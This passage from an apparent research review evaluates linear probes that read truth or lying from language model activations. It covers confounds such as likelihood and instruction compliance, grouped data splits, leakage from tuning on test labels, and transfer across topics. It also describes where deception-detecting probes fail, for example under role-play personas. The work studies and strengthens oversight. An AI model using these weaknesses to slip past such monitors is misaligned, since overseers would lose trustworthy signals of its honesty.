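| True and false statements, plain text | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 | 0.607 |
| The same statements in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 | 0.824 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 | 0.438 |
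| Role-play with a reason to lie or not | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 | 0.819 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.901 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 | 0.325 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 | 0.655 |
| Replacement probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

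Every earlier probe scored below chance on at least one of the three tests. Compliance was the hardest test, and the only earlier probe that did well on it got every persona belief comparison wrong.

Matching labels can't explain all of these failures. The probe trained on plain statements scored 0.070 on the compliance test, even though its training data contained no instructions and so compliance could not have predicted the label. The model may use overlapping directions for false statements and for replies that break instructions. If f has a large enough component along t, a probe with weights exactly along t will still invert when truth and compliance disagree. The test may also be measuring a broader notion of correctness, since "(13)" is the right number but the wrong reply to a request for square brackets.

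### A probe trained on the exceptions

The replacement probe is trained on examples that separate truth from likelihood and compliance. Von Klinski and colleagues used statements about city locations, Spanish translations and the symbols of chemical elements, in three equally weighted formats. In the first two, the user asks for a fact and the model replies with an affirmative or a negated statement, which may be true or false. The third is a yes-or-no question with a system prompt instructing the model to give the wrong answer. For example, the model is told to say "No" to everything, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labeled true even though it breaks the instruction. It is also very unlikely, because the models put more than 99 percent of the probability for the two answers on the wrong one.

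The researchers fitted a logistic regression probe to the activation at the model's end-of-turn marker. In the other two models they tested, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, the probe scored at least 0.988 on all three tests.

The forced wrong answers seem to account for most of the improvement. The chat version of the statement probe already used the same token and the same statements about cities and Spanish words. When von Klinski and colleagues added only the forced questions for those two topics, the probe's score on Llama rose from 0.105 to 1.000 on compliance, from 0.791 to 1.000 on persona belief, and from 0.885 to 0.975 on answers under the same character prompt.

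The researchers acknowledge that the perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because they chose the training data to break the link between each property and truth. The probe may simply have learned to favor disobedient or unlikely answers, which would help on both tests, but another experiment makes that less plausible. When the researchers put the same pairs of answers under an ordinary assistant prompt, where the true answer is usually likelier and doesn't conflict with the assigned role, the replacement probe scored 0.978 on Llama. It therefore worked whether these properties agreed or disagreed with truth.

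A probe that passes all three tests can still fail elsewhere. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.990 on each test, but only 0.171 when the true and false answers appeared under the same character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign that there are more confounding properties to find. Their own probe's lowest score for a single character was 0.693, when Gemma 3 27B played a wizard from the world of Harry Potter. They suggest that fictional worlds are harder because the model's training text describes them at length, so facts about those worlds may be entangled with facts about the real one.

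## Ways to split the data and what each one tests

Researchers needed specially written answers to tell truth apart from likelihood or compliance. It is often easier to check whether a probe relies on stored names, sentence frames or topic-specific rules, because researchers can split their existing statements differently between training and test. The table lists six ways to split them, roughly from the weakest test to the strictest.

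| Split | What training and test data still share | What it rules out | What could still explain a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Names, facts, templates, topics | Memory of the exact test statements | Memory of names or near-copies, wording, likelihood |
| Pair-grouped | Names that occur in several pairs, templates, topics | Memory of a statement's partner | Memory of names, wording, likelihood |
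| Entity-disjoint | Templates, relation, source | Memory of names and of pairs of names | Wording, a direction that works in only one template, likelihood |
| Template-held-out | Relation, and names unless these are also separated | Cues tied to one sentence frame | Memory of names or pairs, likelihood |
| Relation- or topic-held-out | Style, polarity, often the author | Rules that work for only one relation or topic | Likelihood, or any cue common to all the topics |
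| Dataset-held-out | Whatever the datasets happen to have in common | Habits of one dataset | Likelihood, common belief |

The order of these splits is only approximate. A template-held-out split can reuse every city and country from the training data, so it tests for memorized names less strictly than an entity-disjoint split does.

### Keeping related statements together

A random split guarantees only that the probe has not trained on the exact test statements, provided the dataset has no duplicates. The more items there are about one question or entity, the likelier it is to appear on both sides. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) works this out for a dataset with ten answers to each question and three quarters of all answers in the training set. A question avoids overlap only if all ten of its answers land on the same side, so the probability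 of overlap is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.944

Splitting by question instead barely changes the sizes of the training and test sets, so readers cannot infer the type of split from them. A paper needs to state which split it used.

A pair-grouped split keeps closely related items on the same side of the split. For example, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) puts all the answers to a TruthfulQA question in the same half of the data, so no probe trains on one answer to a question and then scores another.

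The effect of keeping pairs together depends on how statements are paired. Grouping city statements by city puts "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan" in the same set. Memorizing "Paris" then doesn't help the probe, but the countries still appear in both the training and test sets, so memorized country names can still distort the score.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad group statements by the pair of names they contain and keep each group in one part of the split. They divide three datasets, about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, into training (about 55 percent), calibration (20 percent) and test (25 percent) sets. "Paris is in France" always stays with "Paris is not in France", but "Paris is in Japan" may be in a different set. Individual names therefore recur across sets, but remembering them should make little difference.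 Each group has the same two names in a true statement and in a false one, so every name has nearly equal numbers of true and false statements in each set.

Gekhman and colleagues began with questions already split into training and test sets, so they filtered out repeated questions and reversed spouse facts instead of assigning groups. Their other relations don't need the second filter. In questions about authorship, for example, a book can be the subject but never the answer. Filters like these remove only the overlaps that researchers anticipate. All four relations appear in both training and test sets, so the results are about new facts within familiar relations.

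A score can be hard to interpret when the same entities appear in both training and test. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) asked models for the catalog identifiers of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, then predicted which responses contained identifiers that don't exist. They kept all responses to a prompt together, but the same identifier could appear in both training and test. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a classifier given only the identifiers reached an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.944 for one given activations. The identifier-only classifier may have relied partly on the form of invented identifiers, rather than only on memorizing identifiers from training. Li and colleagues tried other groupings, including one based on identifiers, but concluded that their data could not support an estimate of performance on identifiers absent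 from training.

### Splitting by entity when a statement names two

In an entity-disjoint split, no name appears in both the training and test sets. This is simple to arrange if each statement has one entity, but a city statement has two, and they may be assigned to different sets.

1. Merge different names for the same entity, such as "Mumbai" and "Bombay".
2. Choose some of the countries at random for the test side, and put the others on the training side.
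3. Put each city on the same side as the country it is really in.
4. Keep a statement if its city and the country it names are on the same side, and drop it otherwise.
5. Count the true and false statements that remain on each side.

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* applies the same rule to pairs of related words, dropping any pair whose words fall on opposite sides of the split. This can lose a lot of data. If each entity independently has a probability s of going to the test side, a share s² of the statements remains for testing, (1 − s)² remains for training, and 2s(1 − s) is lost. For s = 0.2, that is 4 percent for testing, 64 percent for training and 32 percent lost.

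Splitting city statements by country removes only false statements, because a true statement always names the city's own country. For example, a dataset might have 1,500 statements, one true and one false for each of 750 cities. If the 20 percent of countries held out for testing contain 150 of the cities, all 150 true statements about those cities remain in the test set. A false statement about one of them remains only if the country it names is also held out, which happens about 20 percent of the time.

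| | True statements | False statements (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept for testing | 150 | 30 |
| Kept for training | 600 | 480 |
| Dropped | 0 | 240 |

A probe that labels every statement true would now have an accuracy of 0.83 on the test set. Chance AUROC is still 0.5, but the estimate depends on only 30 false statements. If a probe correctly rejects 90 percent of false statements, the standard error of that rate is 5.5 percentage points with 30 false statements and 2.4 with 150. Discarding 120 true statements would restore the balance but leave only 60 statements in the test set.

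A better solution is to divide the countries first and then write the false statements, taking each wrong country from the same side of the split as the city. If France and Japan are on the test side and Canada is on the training side, "The city of Paris is in Japan" is allowed but "The city of Paris is in Canada" is not. This gives 150 true and 150 false statements for testing and 600 of each for training, and no statements have to be dropped.

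The new draws should still favor countries with many true statements, so that a country's name doesn't predict the label. This is impossible if more than half of the cities on one side of the split are in the same country. If 100 of the 150 test cities were in China, 100 true statements would end in "China", but at most 50 false ones could, because only the other 50 cities could have China as their false country. The probe never trained on China, so it could not have learned this imbalance, but its score would still shift if it happened to rate all statements about China high or low. Repeating the split with different countries shows how much the score depends on which countries are held out.

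Researchers can't redraw the false statements in a dataset that someone else wrote. They can instead sort the entities into groups so that no statement links two groups, and keep each group on one side of the split. In the city dataset, a true statement links Paris to France, a false one might link Paris to Japan, and another true one links Japan to Tokyo. The 750 false statements connect countries at random, so nearly all the entities probably belong to one large group, which researchers can't divide without dropping statements.

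### New templates, topics and datasets

An entity-disjoint split can still use one template throughout. Testing on a new template checks whether the probe depends on the old one, but the result is ambiguous if the facts are the same. For example, negated city statements repeat every city–country pair from the affirmative ones, which is why Garg's text-only classifier scored 0.35 on them.

Holding out entities and templates separately helps researchers tell which one causes a drop in accuracy. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on template A with one group of cities and countries, and it scores 0.95 on those names in that template. The researcher then tests it on template A with new names, on template B with the original names, and on template B with new names. If the accuracies are 0.94, 0.70 and 0.69, the main problem is probably the template, whereas if they are 0.72, 0.93 and 0.71, it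 is probably the names.

Holding out a topic changes the names, the relation and usually the template together. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network on OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b activations for statements about five topics, then tested it on a sixth. This leave-one-topic-out split makes it hard for a probe to succeed by remembering facts or by learning a rule that works for only one topic. A probe can still succeed by using a cue that predicts truth in all six topics, and Levinstein and Herrmann's later results on negated statements suggested that such probes had relied on one.

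Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train each probe on one of three datasets and test it on the other two. A probe trained on city locations, for example, is tested on statements about medicines and words. The topic, relation and source database all change. However, the same researchers wrote all three datasets, with "is" and "is not" in each, so conventions common to all three remain.

### Matching the groups to the cue

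A grouped split removes a remembered cue only if the cue stays within one group. Garg's analysis of datasets that Gurnee and Tegmark published in 2024 gives two contrasting cases. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes to predict the locations of named places and the dates of people, creative works and headlines. Their released splits keep all works by the same creator together, and do the same for New York places that belong to the same complex.

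Garg set a floor for probe scores by measuring how well spelling alone predicts the answers, using runs of two to four characters from each name. Scores are values of R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. In the creative works data, each item gives the creator's name and the title. If a creator's works had appeared in both the training and test sets, a classifier could have learned roughly when the creator was active and used that to date the test works. The floor for creative works was 0.16, with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 0.28, far below the 0.79 and 0.89 scored by published probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B.

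For New York places, the floor was 0.33 despite the grouping, and probes on the same two models scored 0.22 and 0.36. Garg suggests that borough names and numbers recur across complexes, so keeping each complex together does not remove them. Holding out whole boroughs would better separate the borough names. Gurnee and Tegmark ran that stricter test, and their probes did only slightly better than chance.

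The two floors come from different datasets, so the difference between them does not measure how much grouping removed. Measuring that would require recomputing each floor with a random split. Still, the New York case is a warning for truth probes. Grouping statements by city leaves the same country names in both the training and test sets, and grouping by city and country still leaves "not" and sentence length as possible cues.

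### Choosing settings inside the training groups

Besides fitting a probe's weights, researchers choose a layer, a cut-off and the strength of regularization (the penalty on large weights). If they use test labels for any of these choices, information about the test groups leaks into the probe, even if they fit the weights without any test statements.

Suppose that no layer of a 32-layer model contains any useful signal, and that the test set has 100 statements, half of them true. Accuracy at each layer would vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors at different layers were independent, choosing the layer with the highest test accuracy would give about 0.60 on average. With 400 test statements, it would give about 0.55. Neighboring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller, but strict splits leave small test sets, which increase it. Choosing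 the cut-off that scores best on the test labels also inflates accuracy, because that cut-off does at least as well on them as any cut-off fixed in advance.

To avoid this, researchers can divide the groups into three sets, for fitting, validation and testing. They fit a probe with each combination of settings, keep the combination that does best on the validation groups, refit the probe on the fitting and validation groups together, and score it once on the test groups. Garg followed this procedure for Othello-GPT, using eight positions from each of 1,000 games. He split the data by game, with 60 percent for fitting, 20 percent for choosing the layer and type of classifier, and 20 percent for the final test.

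Li and colleagues repeated the procedure with five different test portions. They chose among four regularization strengths by grouped cross-validation within each training portion, and computed word statistics and averages from the training portion alone. They had decided in advance to use the layer 70 percent of the way through the model.

If the fitting and validation data share names with each other but not with the test data, the test score is still a fair measure of the chosen probe, although selecting the probe on the validation data may have favored settings that suit memorization.

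Keeping groups apart may not be enough if the validation data differs from the test data in other ways. Garg chose the text-only classifier for city statements by comparing scores on validation statements whose city–country pairs were absent from the fitting data. None of the options was useful on these statements. On a scale where 0 means no better than always predicting the overall share of true statements, small decision trees scored 0.035 and a linear classifier 0.001. Garg chose the trees because of this small difference, and they then produced the floor of 0.35 on the negated statements.

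A layer that does better in validation can also do worse on a new task, as happened with Yen's probes for conflicts between a passage and a model's knowledge. When matched examples were kept in the same split, average held-out accuracy was 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28. Yen then tested whether the probes could separate cases where the model corrected an altered year in a biography from cases where it copied it. On this task, AUROC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28. But choosing layer 28 because of the 0.98 would mean selecting on test data, and random directions at that layer had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91.

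For a test on new topics, validation should therefore also hold out whole topics. With six topics, researchers can set one aside for testing and compare settings by leaving out each of the other five in turn. Repeating this for each test topic requires 30 validation fits per combination of settings, which takes little compute for a linear probe. Azaria and Mitchell did not tune hyperparameters, but they compared five layers. Anyone who quotes only the best of the five scores is using the test topics to choose a layer.

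### What strict splits cost

Strict splits often leave too little data for the intended comparison. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* studies errors that two models share, and excludes any comparison with fewer than 20 shared errors. When training and test data came from the same dataset, this rule removed 144 of 498 comparisons for mass-mean probes and 265 for logistic regression. No comparisons remained for RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

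Holding out a whole dataset can ease the shortage of test errors. When probes were trained on the other four datasets and tested on all of RTE, 36 of its 105 comparisons had enough errors for mass-mean probes and 51 had enough for logistic regression. By contrast, an entity-disjoint split of one dataset usually shrinks both the training and test sets.

The number of statements can also overstate the amount of evidence. Suppose a test set has 300 statements, ten about each of 30 countries. A probe that misjudges one statement about Peru may well misjudge the others. If the correlation between errors within a country is 0.2, the accuracy estimate is about as precise as one from 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or roughly 107, independent statements. Garg therefore computed intervals by resampling whole creators and whole complexes, which helps explain why the interval for creative works is so wide.

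A drop in score on a new topic is also hard to attribute, because the probe may have lost a shortcut or the new topic may differ in other ways. In *Dive into the Chasm*, Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024) studied this drop in older language models, with probes for grammar, names and opinions instead of truth. Their main dataset contained 25,492 arguments about eight topics, such as gun control and nuclear energy. They compared ordinary splits with splits that held out whole topics, using macro F1 (F1 averaged over the categories) on a scale from 0 to 100.

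Holding out topics lowered the average score by 0.5 points for identifying parts of speech, 4.5 for classifying names, and 11.0 for judging whether an argument was for or against its topic. The drop was largest on the task most closely tied to the topic. Holding out topics also changed how the models ranked. On judging arguments, BART ranked first with the ordinary split, at 60.8, but third with the topics held out, at 44.4.

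The results for names suggest that most of the drop came from something other than a larger share of unfamiliar names. Across five of the models, 35 percent of the test names were absent from training in the ordinary split, compared with 49 percent when topics were held out. In the ordinary split, the models scored about 7 points higher on familiar names than on unfamiliar ones. The larger share of unfamiliar names would therefore lower the average by about 0.14 × 7, or 1 point, but the actual drop for these models was 4.5 points. Even on familiar names, they scored about 3.5 points lower when the topics were new. This estimate is rough because F1 scores don't combine exactly like this.

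A stricter split can raise the score. Tong and colleagues' keyword detector for Llama had an AUROC of about 0.91 when they held out people within ScientistQA, and the same detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. They suspect that the new questions were easier for the detector because the set included only questions for which the model had information about both candidates.

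A reference probe, trained and tested within the new topic, helps to interpret a low transfer score. If it also does poorly, the activations may contain little usable information about truth for that topic. If it does well, the information is there but the transferred probe's weights don't suit it. For the task with altered years, Yen's reference probes scored at least 0.98 at every layer, including those where the transferred probe failed. However, similar probes also separated two versions of the biographies perfectly when there was no conflict to detect. A reference probe can therefore exploit shortcuts in the new data, so it too needs a grouped split and a text-only floor.

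## Results on held-out topics and datasets

Early work on truth probes often used one dataset for both training and testing. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a probe can score well in this setup and still fail on other datasets. Probes trained on TruthfulQA answers, using the activations of LLaMA-2-7B-chat, were about 80 percent accurate on held-out TruthfulQA answers but barely above chance on eight other datasets.

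They trained on 41 datasets instead. The eight test datasets cover three kinds of task absent from the new training data: answering short factual questions, summarizing, and choosing how a passage continues. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with chance at 50.

| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression | Mass-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 82.3 | 77.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Eight other datasets | 54.4 | 50.7 |
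| 41 datasets from other tasks | The same eight | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| The 41, plus other datasets for the test task | The same eight | 71.4 | 69.5 |
| The 41, plus the training parts of all eight | The same eight | 79.1 | 71.6 |

Variety mattered more than quantity, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. The gain over asking the model whether each answer was correct was smaller, because asking scored 64.8. The mass-mean probe trained on other tasks reached 77.1 on Mistral-7B and 73.9 on LLaMA-2-13B-chat, but asking LLaMA-2-13B-chat scored 72.7.

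Liu and colleagues take these results as a sign that one linear boundary separates correct from incorrect text across tasks. However, GPT-4 wrote the false answers for many of the datasets, including TriviaQA, so some of the transfer could come from a probe learning GPT-4's style on the training tasks and using it on the test tasks. GPT-4's style can't explain the results on choosing a continuation, where the wrong options came with the datasets and accuracies ranged from 59.5 to 73.1. But the right continuation is usually also the more plausible one, so the probe could be detecting likelihood rather than correctness on those tasks.

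### Probes for a model's own answers

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They gave three models questions from seven datasets and had a language model mark the answers against a key. Four datasets cover general knowledge or reading comprehension, one covers biology, and two cover math. Their logistic regression probes predict whether an answer is correct, using the activation at the end of the answer.

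Azizian and colleagues report their main results for the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Probes transferred among three datasets of general factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but AUROC dropped a lot for most other combinations. To find out why, they measured the cosine between each pair of probes' weight vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Most cosines were below 0.5, but the cosine was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, between which probes transferred well.

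Across the 42 combinations of training and test dataset, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59, so cosine accounts for about 35 percent of the variation in transfer. Azizian and colleagues say the difference in directions causes the failures, but a correlation cannot establish that.

"Orthogonal" is also a strong word for these cosines. This model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 would be low for two probes of the same property, but much higher than unrelated directions would give.

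Two probes can also give similar scores despite a low cosine. Suppose the activations vary independently along two axes, with a standard deviation of 10 along the first and 1 along the second. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of 0.83 because the activations vary much more along the first axis, where the weights match. A Mahalanobis cosine adjusts for such differences in variation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, it accounts for 98 percent of the variation in transfer between domains.

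Azizian and colleagues have better evidence than the cosines. For each dataset, they trained a probe on the other six, and it did substantially worse on that dataset than a probe trained on it directly. They also fitted a weighted sum of the six probes, choosing the weights with labeled answers from the seventh dataset. Even with those labels, no combination matched the seventh dataset's own probe. A more flexible classifier, which could send different inputs to different small networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

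With its default cut-off, a probe trained on six datasets classified an average of 34 percent of the wrong answers in the seventh as correct. In the worst fifth of the runs, the figure was at least 69 percent.

### Statements with a third label

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote datasets about cities, medicines and words, with statements closer to the simple ones used in early probe research. They added a third label, "neither", for statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

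Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared three binary probes, which learn only the labels "true" and "false", with two three-class probes. They used conformal prediction to add a "neither" output to the binary probes. This method compares a new example's score with the scores of labeled examples and keeps every label that remains credible. If it kept both labels or none, they counted the result as "neither". One three-class probe is a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, applied to the last token. The other is their own method, sAwMIL, which uses every token and can abstain.

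Scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. Each score is an average over the 16 models and the two datasets not used in training.

| Probe | Trained on cities | Trained on medicines | Trained on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean (binary) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Supervised PCA (binary) | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Bürger's truth and polarity probe (binary) | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
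| SVM (three-class) | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| sAwMIL, without abstentions | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| sAwMIL, all statements | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The last two rows differ because sAwMIL abstains on hard statements, and excluding those raises its score. Across all statements, it scores only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the SVM.

The binary probes' scores may also understate how well they separate true statements from false ones. Given the shares of the three labels in these datasets, a probe that separated true from false perfectly but never answered "neither", and labeled half of the "neither" statements true, would score about 0.64, 0.59 and 0.72 in the table's three columns. Bürger's probe is not far below these scores in the last two columns, so the extra label could explain much of its gap from the three-class probes. The mass-mean probe scores so far below them that the extra label probably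 isn't its only problem.

Three-class probes may have an advantage that has little to do with truth. Invented names are unfamiliar to a model in all three datasets, so a probe that recognizes unfamiliar names can identify "neither" statements on any topic. Separate scores for distinguishing true from false statements would show how much of the transfer remains without that help. The scores are also somewhat optimistic because they come from the layer that did best on each test dataset. The choice of layer can matter a great deal, since Poulis and colleagues found that layers with equally good scores on familiar statements can transfer very differently.

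The score also depends on which dataset is the target. With sAwMIL and no abstentions allowed, the results were:

| Training data | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

A probe trained on medicines did better on cities than on new statements about medicines, so a probe's score on its own topic is not an upper limit on its score on other topics. It is better to compare different probes on the same test dataset. On medicines, the probe trained on words scored 0.07 lower than the one trained on medicines, and the probe trained on cities scored 0.17 lower. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that the word dataset gives better transfer because it covers more varied subjects.

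### What separates the successes from the failures

Transfer between sets of simple statements can be excellent, as Marks and Tegmark found when they trained probes on number comparisons and tested them on Spanish translations. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports good transfer across most of its domains, which include definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Its probes failed on lies that tell users what they want to hear and on lies in cases that invert the usual expectation of honesty.

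The failures in question answering may be due to the source of the errors as well as the format. In datasets of simple statements, the researcher chooses the false sentences and can make them resemble the true ones. When a model writes the answers, its mistakes occur mostly on questions that are hard for it. A probe can then do well by detecting difficulty or low confidence, but it may not work on another topic, because hard biology questions and hard arithmetic problems may not produce similar activations. Azizian and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence against a universal detector of a model's mistakes, but weaker evidence about statements the model did not write.

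Training on several datasets improves transfer, but doesn't make it as good as training on the target. Liu and colleagues reached 69.2 percent with several training datasets, up from 54.4 percent with TruthfulQA alone, but logistic regression reached 79.1 percent when it was trained on the test datasets too. Liu and colleagues found large gains, while Azizian and colleagues concluded that a mixture of tasks doesn't solve the problem. The studies seem to disagree partly because Liu and colleagues compared their result with training on one dataset, while Azizian and colleagues emphasize the remaining gap from training on the target.

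Larger models often do better, but they usually differ from smaller ones in other ways too. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained sAwMIL on cities and tested it on medicines, the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.52 and the 14B version scored 0.62. The chat version of the 7B model scored 0.74, so further training on conversations made more difference than doubling the size. Chat models averaged 0.77 across all transfer tests and base models averaged 0.68, although Gemma 7B was an exception. Knowledge of the subject may also help. The highest score from cities to medicines, 0.78, came from a Llama 3 model tuned for medicine, but another such model scored 0.62, the same as the base Llama 3 8B.

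### Four explanations for a drop

A probe may lose accuracy on a new dataset because it relied on a shortcut that doesn't work there. This plausibly explains much of the drop when probes trained on TruthfulQA are tested on other datasets, since the wording of TruthfulQA's answers reveals a lot about whether they are true. A text-only classifier trained on the first dataset and tested on the second can show whether wording stops predicting truth, but it can't show whether the likelihood a language model assigns to the text also stops predicting it.

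The scores may instead have shifted up or down together. Liu and colleagues' probes have no constant term and classify an answer as correct whenever w·h is at least zero, so their accuracy could be near 50 percent even if correct answers still tend to score higher than incorrect ones. Azizian and colleagues report AUROC, which such a shift does not change, so the probe failures they found need another explanation.

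A third possibility is that the new domain has its own truth direction. Azizian and colleagues' results fit this, since local probes, trained on each target dataset, did well where the transferred probes failed. But the local scores, like those of any reference probe, need checking with a grouped split and a text-only floor.

Finally, the model may not have learned the facts, in which case the local probe should do badly too. This may explain part of the difficulty with medicines, where the sAwMIL probe scored 0.79 even when trained on medicines, compared with 0.96 when trained and tested on cities. The gap could also arise because the statements about medicines are less consistent in style. Checking the model's own answers would help show whether it has learned the facts, but a model can store a fact and still fail to use it when answering.

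These explanations can apply together. For example, a probe might lose a shortcut on questions about medicines and also find less knowledge to detect.

### Training and testing on altered wording

In most transfer tests, the training data differs from the test data, so a low score could come from either the probe or the activations. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) removed this difference in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by altering whole datasets, then training and testing new probes on the altered statements. If a probe scored poorly on misspelled text only because its weights were wrong for that text, training on misspelled text should fix the problem.

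Their alterations were:

- between one and five random character changes in a statement
- stray punctuation, inserted every 5 to 25 characters
- unusual word order, in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*
- machine translation into French or Spanish
- negation, with the label reversed

The study covers ten models and four datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's True-False statements. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the linear probe and a small neural network both had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False set. AUROC fell as the alterations made the text less likely under the model. The researchers found the same decline when they asked the model whether each statement was correct and used the probability of its answer.

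Negation did not hurt either kind of probe. The probes had been trained on negated statements, so Haller and colleagues attribute the failures in earlier transfer tests to the trained probes rather than to the model's representations. Translation clearly lowered AUROC even though the text became no less likely on average, contrary to what they expected from likelihood.

Gaps in the model's knowledge do not seem to explain the decline. Haller and colleagues repeated the test on questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, keeping only those the model answered correctly in their original form. AUROC started higher on these questions but fell about as steeply.

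The design rules out a mismatch between training and test wording as the explanation. It shows that truth becomes harder to read at the chosen layer and token when the wording is strange, but not that the information has disappeared from the model. Haller and colleagues chose the layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, although a model might need more layers to make sense of misspelled text. A typo in a name can also change the claim itself, as when "Niger" becomes "Nigeria".

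The probes may also have lost a shortcut, despite the matched training. Typos give the same name a different spelling in each statement, which could hinder a probe that relies on memorized names. They could also obscure the differences in likelihood between true and false statements. The probes had some opportunity to use both cues, because the researchers mixed all topics across the training and test folds. For the same reason, the 0.96 is not a score on held-out topics.

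The differences between models are less certain than the decline in AUROC. Haller and colleagues fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is, and compared the slopes. For the neural-network probe on True-False, the slope was −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B, −0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B and −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B. They describe these slopes as standardized, but a standardized slope with one predictor cannot be below −1, so the scale is unclear. A larger model may also assign lower perplexity to text with typos, in which case the same loss of AUROC would occur over a smaller range of perplexity and produce a steeper line. A flat line can mean that the probe was never accurate enough to lose much, which is why Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of sizes. Its AUROC on the original statements was only 0.59.

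### One direction or several

Liu and colleagues, like Bürger and colleagues before them, think that a shared truth direction probably exists and that probes miss it because their training data is too narrow. This view explains why more varied training data helps, why adding opposites improves transfer, and why a probe trained on number comparisons can work on statements about Spanish words.

Azizian and colleagues conclude that models probably have several "geometries of truth", which are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent". This view accounts for the low cosines, the isolation of math and biology, and the failure to rebuild one task's probe from the other six.

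*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* combines the two: some directions work across all domains, some in a few, and some in only one. The researchers found examples of each by erasing directions from the activations. When they altered the activations to change the model's output, the domain-specific directions had more effect than the general ones, so the general directions may matter less to what the model writes.

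A simple calculation shows how much the combined view can explain. Suppose that truth in domain k shifts an activation by g + sₖ and falsehood shifts it by −(g + sₖ), where g is common to all domains and sₖ is specific to domain k. These vectors are all perpendicular to one another. The vector g has length 1, each sₖ has a squared length of 3, and the activations also contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

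A mass-mean probe trained on one domain then has weights proportional to g + s₁. Its AUROC is 0.998 in its own domain and 0.76 in a new one. The cosine between two such probes is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, even though both contain the shared direction.

Averaging over K training domains preserves the shared direction g and shrinks the squared length of the domain-specific part to 3/K. AUROC in a new domain rises to 0.88 with six training domains and 0.91 with 41, but it cannot exceed 0.92, the score of a probe that uses g alone. Low cosines, gains from adding training domains and a lasting gap to the local probe can therefore occur together when a shared direction exists.

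If g is zero, AUROC in a new domain stays at 0.5 however many domains the probe is trained on. Success after training on every domain together is much weaker evidence of a shared direction than success on domains left out of training. In the same calculation, with g at zero and each sₖ long enough to keep the local score at 0.998, a probe averaged over seven domains would have an AUROC of 0.86 in each of them, even though it would only be the sum of seven unrelated directions. Azizian and colleagues similarly found that a probe trained on all seven datasets performed about as well as the sum of seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than each separate probe on its own dataset.

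The above-chance scores on left-out tasks and topics are evidence that the domains share some component. They don't establish that this component is truth, because the domains could also share likelihood, familiar wording or a common author. Distinguishing these explanations requires training on many domains, testing on a left-out domain where likely statements are often false, and comparing the result with that of a probe trained on the left-out domain itself.

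## What accuracy and AUROC show and hide

Liu and colleagues measured transfer by accuracy, while Azizian and colleagues used AUROC, so their results would be hard to compare even on the same datasets. The two measures tend to agree when the test statements resemble the training statements, but on a new topic AUROC can be perfect while accuracy is at chance.

### When all the scores shift

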